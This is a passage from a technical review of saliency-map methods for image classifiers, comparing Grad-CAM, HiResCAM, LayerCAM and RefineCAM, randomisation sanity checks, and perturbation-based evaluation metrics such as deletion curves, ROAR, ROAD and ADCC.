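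A method that shares one weight across a channel can highlight a disconnected cell, even if it computes gradients more carefully. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) replaces Grad-CAM's average gradients with averages along a path from a baseline. This amounts to averaging the Grad-CAM maps of several images between the baseline and the photograph, and because each map can highlight a disconnected cell, their average can too. *Relevance-CAM* (2021) takes its channel weights from LRP and has the same limitation. By contrast, the path method in *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* keeps a separate value for every cell, so it doesn't highlight disconnected cells.

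### LayerCAM keeps the places but drops the evidence against

LayerCAM, from Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *LayerCAM*, is HiResCAM without the negative gradients:

$$M^{\text{LayerCAM}}_i = \sum_f \max(0,g_{f,i})\,A_{f,i}$$

The four-cell map is [[6, 0], [0, 0]]. The 6 is in the right place, and a disconnected cell would get zero. But the map lacks the −1 in the bottom right, and its total of 6 overstates the score.

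With one channel, HiResCAM produces the same finished heatmap as LayerCAM, because its last step removes negative values anyway. The two methods differ when some channels raise the score at a cell and others lower it. Suppose one channel adds 2 to the score at a cell and another subtracts 6. HiResCAM gives −4 and leaves the cell dark, while LayerCAM gives 2 and highlights it, although the cell lowered the score overall. However, LayerCAM also highlights a cell where +5 and −5 cancel, which HiResCAM leaves dark.

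If the activations are not negative, subtracting the raw HiResCAM map from the raw LayerCAM map gives exactly the evidence against the class at each cell. In the example, the result is [[0, 0], [0, 1]]. *On Thin Ice* (2025) applies both methods to a detector for animals in aerial photographs, where many of the animals are small or partly hidden, because neither method averages over the grid. Software that already computes both maps can use this subtraction to show what counted against a detection.

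### What a finer grid gains and loses

A HiResCAM map is as coarse as the layer it is computed from, so at the last layer of a typical CNN, 49 values fill a heatmap of 50,176 pixels. Interpolation therefore produces 99.9% of what the viewer sees, as *CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) points out for Grad-CAM. Smooth edges in such a heatmap don't show where the region the model used begins or ends.

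An earlier layer has a finer grid. A 56 by 56 grid has 3,136 values, each covering a block 4 pixels wide instead of 32. The layer's receptive fields are also smaller, so a bright cell is better evidence about the pixels it covers. In the dead-zone network, a HiResCAM map from such a layer could also fill the dark band at pixel rows 89 to 170, because the layer's gradients can be nonzero there.

However, the guarantee for linear heads doesn't cover earlier layers. Fu and colleagues published code that checks that, at any layer of a ReLU network, the class score equals the sum of gradient times activation plus a term from the constants. The values at an earlier layer therefore still add up to the score, apart from that term, but each one is a local estimate and not a share that the network added up. Early cells respond to edges and textures that many classes share, and their gradients have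 passed back through more ReLUs. The earlier the layer, the closer HiResCAM comes to Gradient × Input, with the same noise. Grad-CAM has a further problem at early layers because it averages thousands of very different gradients into one weight.

Jalwana and colleagues' method, CAMERAS, instead runs the network on enlarged copies of the photograph, up to about 1,000 pixels wide, and skips any copy that changes the predicted class. It averages the last layer's activations and gradients separately over the remaining copies, then multiplies the two averages cell by cell. Like Cai, they consider the raw gradient at each cell too erratic to use, but this objection doesn't apply to a linear head. In a standard ResNet, the pooled head makes the gradients uniform within each channel, so any added detail must come from the larger activation grids. Because CAMERAS averages over copies, its map describes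 a mixture of enlarged images, not just the image the model classified.

### RefineCAM multiplies shallow maps by deep ones

In May 2026, Domeniconi and colleagues proposed a way to combine the fine grid of a shallow layer with the better class separation of a deep one. RefineCAM takes any method that produces a map at a chosen layer $l$, applies it there and at deeper layers, enlarges all the maps to the size of the image, and multiplies them pixel by pixel:

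$$M^{\text{Refine}}_{l,p} = \prod_{l' \ge l} M_{l',p}$$

A final step rescales the product to between 0 and 1. With four layers, a pixel that scores 0.8 on every map gets 0.41 before rescaling, while a pixel that scores 0.8 on three maps and 0 on the fourth gets 0. The product therefore keeps only places that are bright at every depth. *Shallow Feature Matters for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) had already multiplied shallow and deep feature maps to filter out background noise.

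Domeniconi and colleagues tested RefineCAM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using five methods and four networks. By their composite score, it improved the shallow map in 13 of the 20 combinations and made it worse in 7. Grad-CAM++ on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a recent CNN, rose from 0.47 to 0.65. But four of the five methods got worse on Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer, and Guided Grad-CAM got worse on all four networks. These results don't support the abstract's claim that RefineCAM "consistently outperforms existing methods". On VGG11, for example, the best refined map scored 0.49, while DeepLIFT, an older pixel-level method, scored 0.54.

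The study also doesn't test whether RefineCAM beats an ordinary last-layer map, which is what most people use. It compares original and refined maps that both started from the shallowest layer, where these methods are known to be noisy.

Part of the gain may come from smaller highlights, which the score rewards. Domeniconi and colleagues also tried the geometric mean, the $N$th root of the product of $N$ maps. With LayerCAM, multiplication scored 0.74 and the geometric mean 0.70. Taking a root doesn't change how the pixels rank, so this difference comes from contrast rather than from highlighting better places.

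Multiplying maps makes them less faithful, because the product is not a contribution to anything, even if every map in it is. The product also can't restore a region that any one map omits, as Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge. If you refined HiResCAM this way in the dead-zone network, the zeros from the last layer would again erase rows 89 to 170, which the earlier layer had correctly shown.

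The table compares how much computation each method needs and whether it can highlight a cell (or a pixel, for pixel-level methods) that has no connection to the output. A "no" in the last column rules out only this error. Guided Backpropagation, for example, has a "no" but still gets signs wrong.

| Method | Weighting | Cost per map | Can a disconnected cell light up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gradient alone, at each pixel | One forward and one backward pass | No |
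| Gradient × Input | Gradient times pixel value | One forward and one backward pass | No |
| SmoothGrad | Gradient averaged over noisy copies | One forward and one backward pass per copy | No |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradient averaged along a path, times difference from baseline | One forward and one backward pass per step | No |
| Guided Backpropagation | Backward signal without its negative parts | One forward and one altered backward pass | No |
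| LRP, basic rule | Score divided in proportion to weight times activation | One forward and one altered backward pass | No |
| HiResCAM | Gradient at each cell | One forward and part of a backward pass | No |
| LayerCAM | Positive gradient at each cell | One forward and part of a backward pass | No |
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient of the channel | One forward and part of a backward pass | Yes |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted sum of the channel's positive gradients | One forward and part of a backward pass | Yes |
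| XGrad-CAM | Channel's gradients, weighted by activation | One forward and part of a backward pass | Yes |
| Ablation-CAM | Fall in score without the channel | One forward pass, then one run of the later layers per channel | Yes |
| Score-CAM | Output for the image masked by the channel | One forward pass, then another per channel | Yes |
| RefineCAM | Product of maps from several layers | Depends on the method it refines | Only if every map in the product lights it |

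## Do the maps follow the model, or the image's edges and the architecture?

A saliency method can leave every disconnected cell dark and still produce nearly the same map for any network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no model or training data, so it can't explain a prediction. Yet its output looked strikingly similar to some saliency maps of Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet. The edges also tended to fall on parts of the image that seem relevant to the class, so a viewer could easily mistake an outline of a bird for evidence that the network had used the bird.

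A network may use edges, so a map that resembles the image's edges isn't necessarily wrong. Adebayo and colleagues therefore changed the model, kept the image the same, and checked whether the map changed.

### Random weights

Their first test replaces a network's weights with random numbers. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that explains the learned model should change substantially. In the cascading version, they randomised the layers cumulatively, from the one that produces the class scores back towards the image, and made a new map after each step. Inception v3 took 17 steps. They also randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained. Besides Inception v3, they tested a small CNN and a fully connected network, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

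They compared the maps before and after in four ways. Two used the Spearman correlation, which measures how well the pixel rankings in the two maps agree, once with the signs of the values and once without. The third compared histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which describe the directions of local edges in each map. The fourth used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small windows of the two maps.

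Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when layers were randomized, so Adebayo and colleagues counted both methods as passing. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change on any of the networks, however many layers were randomized. In a separate example, an Inception v4 network estimated children's ages from skeletal radiographs. Its Guided Backpropagation map was almost indistinguishable from the map of the same network with completely random weights.

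With Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized, and the correlation with the original maps stayed high when the signs of the values were ignored. When the signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

Grad-CAM's pass also depends on the measure. By SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 were among the least changed, close to those of Guided Backpropagation. SSIM multiplies a term for the average values in two windows by a term for their patterns, and the pattern term suggests why:

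$$\frac{k+2c}{k+v_1+v_2}$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the variances of the two windows, $c$ is their covariance, and $k$ is a small constant. The windows were 5 pixels wide, and an enlarged Grad-CAM map is almost flat over 5 pixels. When both variances are near zero, this term is near 1 whether or not the maps agree.

### Shuffled labels

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues kept the training procedure but shuffled the training labels to break their link with the images. They trained each network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right, which it could do only by memorising them. On new images it did no better than chance. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If, for example, a CT scan's map stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map couldn't be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

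Plain gradients and SmoothGrad changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's highlights became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation changed visibly but still marked most of a digit's strokes as evidence for the class. Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input changed mostly in sign, and the digit remained easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

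### Multiplying by the image

Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and Gradient × Input always assign zero to black pixels, which make up most of a digit image.

This is enough to produce a very high correlation. Suppose the strokes cover a fifth of the pixels and all have the same brightness, and two networks have unrelated gradients. If the signs are dropped, the background pixels share the lowest rank in both maps and the stroke pixels fill the top fifth in both, in unrelated orders. The Spearman correlation is then 0.98. If the signs are kept, each stroke pixel is as likely to be positive as negative in either map, and the correlation is 0.

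*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows the same effect in a model trained on shuffled labels, whose Gradient × Input map still showed a handwritten 3. LRP, whose basic form is nearly the same as Gradient × Input, still showed the structure of a bird after several blocks of weights were randomized. Modified versions of both methods removed much of this structure.

### How Guided Backpropagation copies the image

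Guided Backpropagation doesn't multiply by the image, so it needs a different explanation. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), which found that it can partly reconstruct the image even with random weights. One hidden layer is enough to show how. Let $x$ be a patch of pixels and let the score be

$$s=\sum_{j=1}^{N} v_j\max(0,\,w_j\cdot x)$$

with all weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The plain gradient adds up $v_j w_j$ over the units that are on. Since $v_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive, the terms cancel on average.

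Guided Backpropagation discards the terms with negative $v_j$, so this cancellation stops. It adds up filters with positive multipliers only, and a unit is on only if its filter matches the patch to some extent. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the filter weights, the average of the filters that are on is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,w_j \mid w_j\cdot x>0\,]=\tau\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert_2}$$

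which is the patch itself, rescaled. With more units, this copy grows in proportion to $N$ while the random scatter grows only with $\sqrt N$. A wide untrained layer therefore gives a fairly clean picture of its input.

Other modified backward rules lose information about the class on the way down. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that the maps of many such methods hardly depend on the later layers. Rules that keep only positive products are easy to analyse. Suppose the backward signal starts as (1, 0) for "horse" and (0, 1) for "dog", and each layer multiplies it by the first matrix below:

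$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\qquad\qquad\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

After three layers, the signals are (14, 13) and (13, 14), so the two classes have almost the same map. The second matrix, which has negative entries, gives (14, −13) and (−13, 14), which are still easy to tell apart. Repeatedly multiplying by positive matrices pushes every starting signal towards the same pattern, and randomizing the weights in the top layers only changes the starting signal.

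*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) splits VGG16 into two streams with non-negative weights and applies LRP to them. After the researchers randomised the network's last three layers, the new maps had a Spearman correlation of about 1.00 with the originals and a HOG similarity of about 0.99. SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56, so the measures again disagreed. The paper attributes the insensitivity to gradients that explode in the non-negative streams and make changes in the last layers insignificant.

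### Edges without training

Convolution can produce an edge-like map even without a modified backward rule. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU, and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units. In a uniform area, the same units are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, and so does the gradient.

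A row of pixels works the same way. Suppose the brightness is 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3 and the untrained filter is (2, −3, 2). The unit centred on the first bright pixel receives 2×1 − 3×3 + 2×3 = −1 and is off, while the units around it are on. Away from the ends of the row, the gradient is 1 in both uniform stretches and −1, 4, −1 across the boundary, so the map marks the edge.

Adebayo and colleagues cite work in which randomly initialised CNNs served as useful starting points for classification, and in which they removed noise from a picture after training on that picture alone. A map that reflects only the architecture may therefore contain real information, but it can't show what a particular network learned.

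In a deep network, noise from shattered gradients probably obscures the edge pattern in the plain gradient, and this may have helped the plain gradient pass.

### Grad-CAM follows brightness in an untrained network

Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in a simple untrained network it tends to highlight any bright part of the image, even a part that the head can't use. This is the theoretical counterpart to their trained network with a dead zone. Their network has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters and a ReLU, which produce feature maps of $N$ cells. Max pooling keeps the highest value in each block of cells and leaves $n$ cells per map. A linear head follows, with its weights for the lower half of the grid set to zero. The filter weights and the remaining head weights are random, with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. If $V$ is greater than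 20, then at every cell $i$, connected or not,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[M^{\text{Grad-CAM}}_i\big]\;\ge\;\frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{N}\;\lVert x_i\rVert_2$$

Here $x_i$ is the patch of pixels under the cell, and $\lVert x_i\rVert_2$, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, is a measure of its brightness. The average value after the ReLU is at least a positive constant times this brightness, so the lower bound doubles when the patch is twice as bright.

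The proof follows the Grad-CAM formula. Each channel weight is an average of random head weights, so it is a normally distributed number with mean zero. The zeros in the lower half reduce its spread but don't affect which cells it applies to. For fixed filters, the map value before the ReLU is then also normal with mean zero:

$$\sum_{f=1}^{V}\alpha_f A_{f,i}\;\sim\;\mathcal N\!\Big(0,\;\frac{\tau^2 n}{2N^2}\sum_f A_{f,i}^2\Big)$$

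The ReLU sets the negative half to zero, so the average is positive and proportional to the standard deviation. The last step shows that the sum of squared activations is unlikely to fall below half its expected value of $V\tau^2\lVert x_i\rVert_2^2/2$.

Under these assumptions, both the bound and the expected value are proportional to brightness. A random filter's response to a patch is normally distributed with standard deviation $\tau\lVert x_i\rVert_2$, so two equally bright patches have the same distribution of activations. Averaging the Grad-CAM maps of many such networks would give a blurred picture of the image's brightness, including the half that none of the networks could use.

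This is compatible with passing the randomisation test because the test compares individual networks. Before the ReLU, a cell in any one of these networks is as likely to be negative as positive, so one set of random weights may brighten it and another leave it dark. The map therefore changes with the weights, which is all the test requires. A method can highlight cells that aren't connected to the output, both before and after randomisation, and still pass.

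A map that follows brightness can be accurate. With a random linear head directly after the feature maps, HiResCAM's average value also grows with brightness at the connected cells, because brighter patches have larger activations there and so contribute more, positively or negatively. Grad-CAM is wrong because it also shows this pattern at cells that contribute nothing.

### Disputes over what a failure means

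Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) review several objections to the test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. In one of these, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the creators of Integrated Gradients, showed that their method passes the cascading test if the comparison keeps the signs. Adebayo and colleagues' own signed correlations support this result. But the original warning still applies to heatmaps that show only absolute values, since most of what the viewer sees in them may come from the image.

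Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that some methods appear to fail sanity checks because of the task. For example, when the images are digits on a black background, even a network that has memorised shuffled labels can tell them apart only by their strokes. A faithful map would therefore highlight the strokes both for this network and for one trained on the correct labels. The result can also depend on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied a smoothed form of Guided Backpropagation to several detectors and singled out one detector for which the method failed.

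Binder and colleagues object mainly that the randomisation test disagrees with tests of faithfulness. They used the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images and three CNNs. In each image, they blurred up to 30 of the regions that a map scored highest and tracked how fast the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, although Guided Backpropagation does poorly on the randomisation test. Several of these researchers helped develop LRP, so they had a stake in the result, but their explanations for the disagreement are easy to check.

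The first explanation is noise. If two maps are unrelated noise, their covariance is zero, and the pattern term in SSIM falls to $k/(k+v_1+v_2)$, which is close to zero when the variances are large. A program that drew random dots would therefore get an almost perfect score without using the network. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) has a companion check that shuffles the image's pixels and keeps the weights. This check has the same weakness, because random dots would change there too.

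The second explanation is that randomising the top of a network leaves the lower layers trained. If those layers don't respond to a lake behind a fisherman, no upper layer can use the lake, and a faithful map should leave it dark before and after randomisation. In a ResNet, skip connections also carry activations around each block, so randomising one layer may change little. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were clearly correlated, so a faithful map should have stayed similar, and the LRP maps hardly changed.

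Strong activations also tend to remain important under random weights. Take two groups of activations, with every member of the first at least $K$ times as large as any member of the second. If the groups are equally large, the chance that the weaker one contributes more than a positive total from the stronger one is at most

$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan K$$

or about 10% for $K=3$ and 3% for $K=10$. The places that activated the trained layers most strongly will therefore often dominate the output of the randomised network too.

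This may explain a result in *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection. The researchers randomised a network in stages and measured the Spearman correlation between the original and new maps for 40 pictures of apple leaves.

| Randomised so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| And the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| And the next group of blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
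| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

With a completely random classifier, Grad-CAM's maps kept a correlation of 0.39 with the original maps, probably because the feature maps below the classifier hadn't changed. *FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because much of its map comes from low-level image structure. That is plausible, but Binder and colleagues' argument suggests that some of the similarity may be legitimate.

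Binder and colleagues accept that a map should respond to the model's weights, but they would use the test only to detect whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. This seems right. A map that doesn't change at all when the whole network is randomised has a serious problem, but a correlation of 0.1 is no better than one of 0.2 unless we know how similar faithful maps would be. Hedström and colleagues later proposed two changes to the test. One averages each map over noisy copies of the image before the comparison, to reduce the influence of noise. The other randomises the whole network and checks whether the map becomes more complex, which avoids the need for a similarity measure.

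### Disputes over what a pass means

Researchers often infer too much from a map passing a randomisation check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its maps changed after randomisation and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The result shows only that the maps depend on the weights. Sarpong and Commey likewise call the checks necessary but not sufficient.

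In *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026), Grad-CAM passed a randomisation test, but this did not predict how its maps would score when pixels were removed or restored. The network identifies diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd. Grad-CAM passed because its maps lost all correspondence to the leaf when Mandal and colleagues randomised the network's head and final stage. They then removed pixels in the order given by the map and measured the area under the curve of the predicted probability, where lower is better. Grad-CAM scored 0.356 and Grad-CAM++ scored 0.340, both worse than the 0.225 for random order. Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the frame, so plenty of evidence remains after the highlighted part is removed. When they restored pixels instead, both methods did slightly better than random order.

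### HiResCAM's untested case

Draelos and Carin argue that HiResCAM avoids the failures found in 2018, but they ran no randomisation test. Searches of the preprint literature found no such test by anyone else. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) has the closest results, which include Grad-CAM and LayerCAM. The researchers randomised every convolutional and fully connected layer of two CNNs but kept the normalisation layers. The table gives the average Spearman correlation without signs for 565 ImageNet photographs. Zero means the rankings are unrelated.

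| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.013 | 0.148 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084 | 0.233 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.207 | 0.277 |
| LRP, basic rule | 0.341 | 0.250 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.007 | 0.020 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.180 | −0.502 |
| LayerCAM | −0.011 | 0.266 |

HiResCAM would score 0.020 on ResNet-50, the same as Grad-CAM. The Grad-CAM maps came from the last convolutional block, which feeds straight into a pooled head, and the two methods are identical there with trained or random weights. Grad-CAM's VGG-16 score doesn't apply to HiResCAM, because VGG-16 has three fully connected layers in its head. LayerCAM's near-zero score is mildly encouraging, because LayerCAM, like HiResCAM, keeps a separate gradient for each cell.

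HiResCAM's proof covers ResNet-50, because a pooled head also computes a weighted sum of the activations. But neither network has a single fully connected layer with a separate weight for every cell, where the proof holds and the two maps can still differ. The four-cell example shows what can happen there. The activations were 3 and 3 in the top row and 0 and 1 in the bottom row. Replace the weights with random ones, say −1 and 2 in the top row and 1 and 1 in the bottom row. The HiResCAM values become

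$$\begin{pmatrix}-3&6\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and the brightest cell moves from the top left to the top right. The average weight is now 0.75, so Grad-CAM multiplies every activation by 0.75, and after rescaling its heatmap is exactly the same as before. Real networks have hundreds of channels, and new weights mix their feature maps differently, which is how Grad-CAM passes.

A low correlation would therefore support HiResCAM with a linear head only weakly, and a high one wouldn't count against it. The proof holds for any weights, so the new map gives the randomised network's exact contributions. If the maps' values before the ReLU are still similar, then the two networks' contributions are similar too. For example, both are zero in the bottom left, where there was no activation to use.

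## How can a map be scored when nobody knows the right answer?

Randomisation tests check only that a map depends on the model, not whether the highlighted pixels mattered to a particular prediction. For an ordinary network and photograph, nobody knows which pixels mattered, so perturbation tests compare the map with the network's own behaviour. A program hides the pixels that the map highlights most strongly, runs the network again and records how the output changes. It repeats this for hundreds or thousands of images and gives each method a single score, but that score also depends on how the program hides pixels and how much of the image the map covers.

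### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced two such tests in *RISE*. For the deletion curve, a program replaces the pixels a few at a time, from the highest map value to the lowest, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. The area under the curve is roughly the average probability over all the steps. If the map gave the important pixels the highest values, the probability falls early and the area is small. The insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a better map gives a larger area.

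A small deletion area means that hiding the top-ranked pixels lowers this network's output quickly, but the output may have fallen for some reason other than the loss of evidence for the class. A correct map can also have a large deletion area. The radiograph network, for example, could identify a hospital from any of dozens of cells, so hiding a few cells that it did use might change almost nothing.

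With a linear head, HiResCAM would score best if the program set cells to zero instead of hiding pixels. The class score falls fastest when the program removes cells in order of contribution, which is HiResCAM's order. In the four-cell network with contributions of 6, 0, 0 and −1, this order gives scores of 5, −1, −1, −1 and 0. Their average is 0.4, the lowest any order can give. Grad-CAM gives the two top cells the same value, so its average is 0.6 if the program removes the top left cell first and 1.8 if it removes the top right one first.

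This guarantee doesn't carry over to pixels, and published tests usually remove pixels. Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, object that removing single pixels doesn't suit maps as coarse as Grad-CAM's. Within each cell of the map, the ranking of pixels comes only from interpolation, and where the ReLU has set a whole region to zero, all the pixels tie. Caicedo and colleagues remove whole regions instead, and they report several metrics because they consider none neutral between families of methods.

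### How little it takes to beat random order

*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (August 2026), an example of current practice, describes a small CNN that recognises 38 hand signs. Its developers ran both tests on 200 images, using a random pixel order for comparison.

| Order of pixels | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
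|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |

They conclude that the highlighted region is the evidence the network relies on. The maps did beat random order, so they weren't useless, but random order is a weak comparison. It scatters the hidden pixels over the whole picture, while any map centred on the hand hides the hand early. A program that simply outlined skin-coloured areas would probably beat random order too, without using the network. A more demanding test would compare the maps with such an outline, or with the Grad-CAM map of another network trained on the same task. Grad-CAM did worse than even random order when Mandal and colleagues deleted pixels from pictures of leaves.

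The random row also suggests that the deletion and insertion tests used different fill-ins, meaning whatever replaces a hidden pixel. When the order is random, an image with 30% of its pixels deleted is equivalent to one with 70% restored. If both tests used the same fill-in, their areas should therefore be equal apart from chance, yet they are 0.211 for deletion and 0.605 for insertion. The study describes a blurred baseline for both, but the deletion test most likely used something harsher, such as black. The difference of 0.394 is three times as large as Grad-CAM's lead over random order in the deletion test.

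### Two ways to deal with the hole

A photograph with patches blacked out is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's probability may fall because the picture is strange, even if the hidden pixels held no evidence. Black can also be evidence for something, such as a black cat. Blurring the patches is less disruptive but leaves large shapes and colours visible, so it may not remove the evidence.

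Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) proposed retraining as a solution in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Make a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels in each image with a constant colour.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

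A large fall in accuracy counts in favor of the saliency method. The network was trained on images with holes, so the holes are familiar to it, and the fall shows that the hidden pixels held information that the rest of the image couldn't replace.

But this measures what the new network can learn from the images, not what the original network used. For example, a classifier might recognise horses only by the copyright tag. A faithful map highlights the tag, ROAR removes it from every picture, and the new network learns to recognise the horses themselves. Accuracy stays high, so the faithful map gets a bad score. If the maps have a different shape for each class, the new network can also learn the class from the outline of the hole. The test also takes a lot of compute, because ten methods at four removal levels require 40 training runs.

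ROAD (remove and debias), from Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, keeps the original network and improves the fill-in. It replaces hidden pixels with a slightly noisy blend of their surroundings, so the holes are harder to see. In the version that Domeniconi and colleagues use, a program hides 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels, once starting with the least important and once with the most important. The score is the average difference between the two resulting probabilities:

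$$\text{ROAD}=\frac14\sum_{k}\big(p^{\text{least}}_k-p^{\text{most}}_k\big)$$

Suppose the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 when the least important pixels are removed first, and 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 when the most important are removed first. The differences are 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, so the score is their average, 0.475. A high score shows that the map separates the pixels that the network's prediction depends on from the rest, at least with this fill-in. But at the 80% level, the program must fill in four fifths of the picture from the remaining fifth, so those images may be unlike the network's training images too.

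ROAD uses only the order of the pixels. Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value in a Grad-CAM++ map to the power of 1/8, which turns a faint 0.1 into a strong 0.75. The ROAD score stayed at 0.71, although a viewer would see a far larger highlight. Deletion and insertion also use only the pixel order, so a good score on any of these tests doesn't show where the red part of a heatmap should end.

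### Average Drop and the half-gray map

Average Drop, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues used for Grad-CAM++, doesn't rank pixels at all. It multiplies the image by the map, so that pixels with a map value of 1 stay as they are and pixels with a value of 0 disappear. Cai gives the formula as

$$\text{AD}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\;y_i-o_i)}{y_i}$$

where $y_i$ is the probability of the predicted class for image $i$ and $o_i$ is its probability for the masked image. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the drop is 33%. (Domeniconi and colleagues print $o_i$ in the denominator, presumably by mistake, because the drop could then exceed 100%.) Lower is better, since a small drop means that the masked image kept enough of what the network needs.

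A map of all ones gets a perfect Average Drop score because it leaves the image untouched. Rewarding broad maps in this way can mislead, as in the Bangla sign language study, where Average Drop was 53.71% for Grad-CAM and 97.40% for the more compact Grad-CAM++ maps. Its developers took this as a sign that the network uses the whole hand, which the broader maps describe more accurately. They may be right, but a broader map would usually lose less probability even if the network ignored the extra area. Grad-CAM's lead in the deletion and insertion tests is better evidence, because those tests don't reward size so directly.

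Researchers have tried to fix this by combining Average Drop with other measures. Complexity is the average value of the map, and lower is better, so a map of all zeros is perfect. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a second map computed from the masked image. ADCC is the harmonic mean of all three, after turning each one so that higher is better:

$$\text{ADCC}=\frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{Coh}}+\dfrac{1}{1-\text{Com}}+\dfrac{1}{1-\text{AD}}}$$

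ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is low if any of its parts is low. The map of all ones has a complexity of 1, so its ADCC is zero.

Domeniconi and colleagues found a map that gets around this. It is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1, which keep the usual rescaling from changing it. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, this nearly uniform map scored about as well as real methods on both Average Drop and ADCC.

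The map is the same for every image, so its coherency is 1, and its complexity is 0.5. If the network recognises the dimmed photographs as well as the originals, the ADCC is 3/(1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75. In Cai's benchmark, Grad-CAM scored 0.771 on ResNet-18 and 0.748 on Swin-L, a large vision transformer. A constant map of 0.4 would score about 0.82 if the network recognised the even darker photographs equally well. Grad-CAM's best score on any of Cai's twelve networks, at the layer before the pooling, was 0.806.

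Domeniconi and colleagues replace Average Drop with ROAD in their own composite score, ARCC, which they also used to judge RefineCAM. The half-gray map then scores badly, because almost all its pixels tie and the "most important" ones are no different from the "least important". But ARCC keeps the other two parts, coherency and complexity, and neither measures faithfulness. A constant map has perfect coherency, and the complexity part penalises a large highlight even if the network used most of the image.

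### Shapes with a known answer

To find out which metrics to trust, Domeniconi and colleagues used their pictures of circles, squares and triangles on *Where's Waldo?* scenes. They took the shape as the correct answer and used cosine similarity to measure how closely each map matched it. They then calculated how strongly each metric correlated with this similarity, using maps made with ten saliency methods and four networks.

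Average Drop agreed least with the known answer, and ARCC agreed most. When the comparison was repeated on FunnyBirds, a separate synthetic dataset with its own scoring system, Average Drop came last again, but ARCC and ROAD were about equal. ARCC may therefore have led on the shapes partly because many of them are small, since a metric that penalises large highlights tends to agree with a small answer.

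All of this assumes that the networks used only the shape. The unrelated backgrounds and the 99% accuracy show that the networks got their information about the class from the shape, but the background could still have affected the score for a particular image. A round face in the crowd might add 2 to the "circle" score while the real triangle adds 10 to the "triangle" score. The network would still answer correctly, and a faithful map for "circle" would have to highlight the face. Domeniconi and colleagues therefore go too far when they call any highlight on the background "definitely an error".

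The background pixels next to the shape also make scoring difficult. A network can detect an edge only by comparing its two sides. To tell an empty circle from a filled one, it also has to respond to the background inside the circle. If the answer key contains only the drawn line, a map loses points for highlighting the interior, even though the network needed those pixels.

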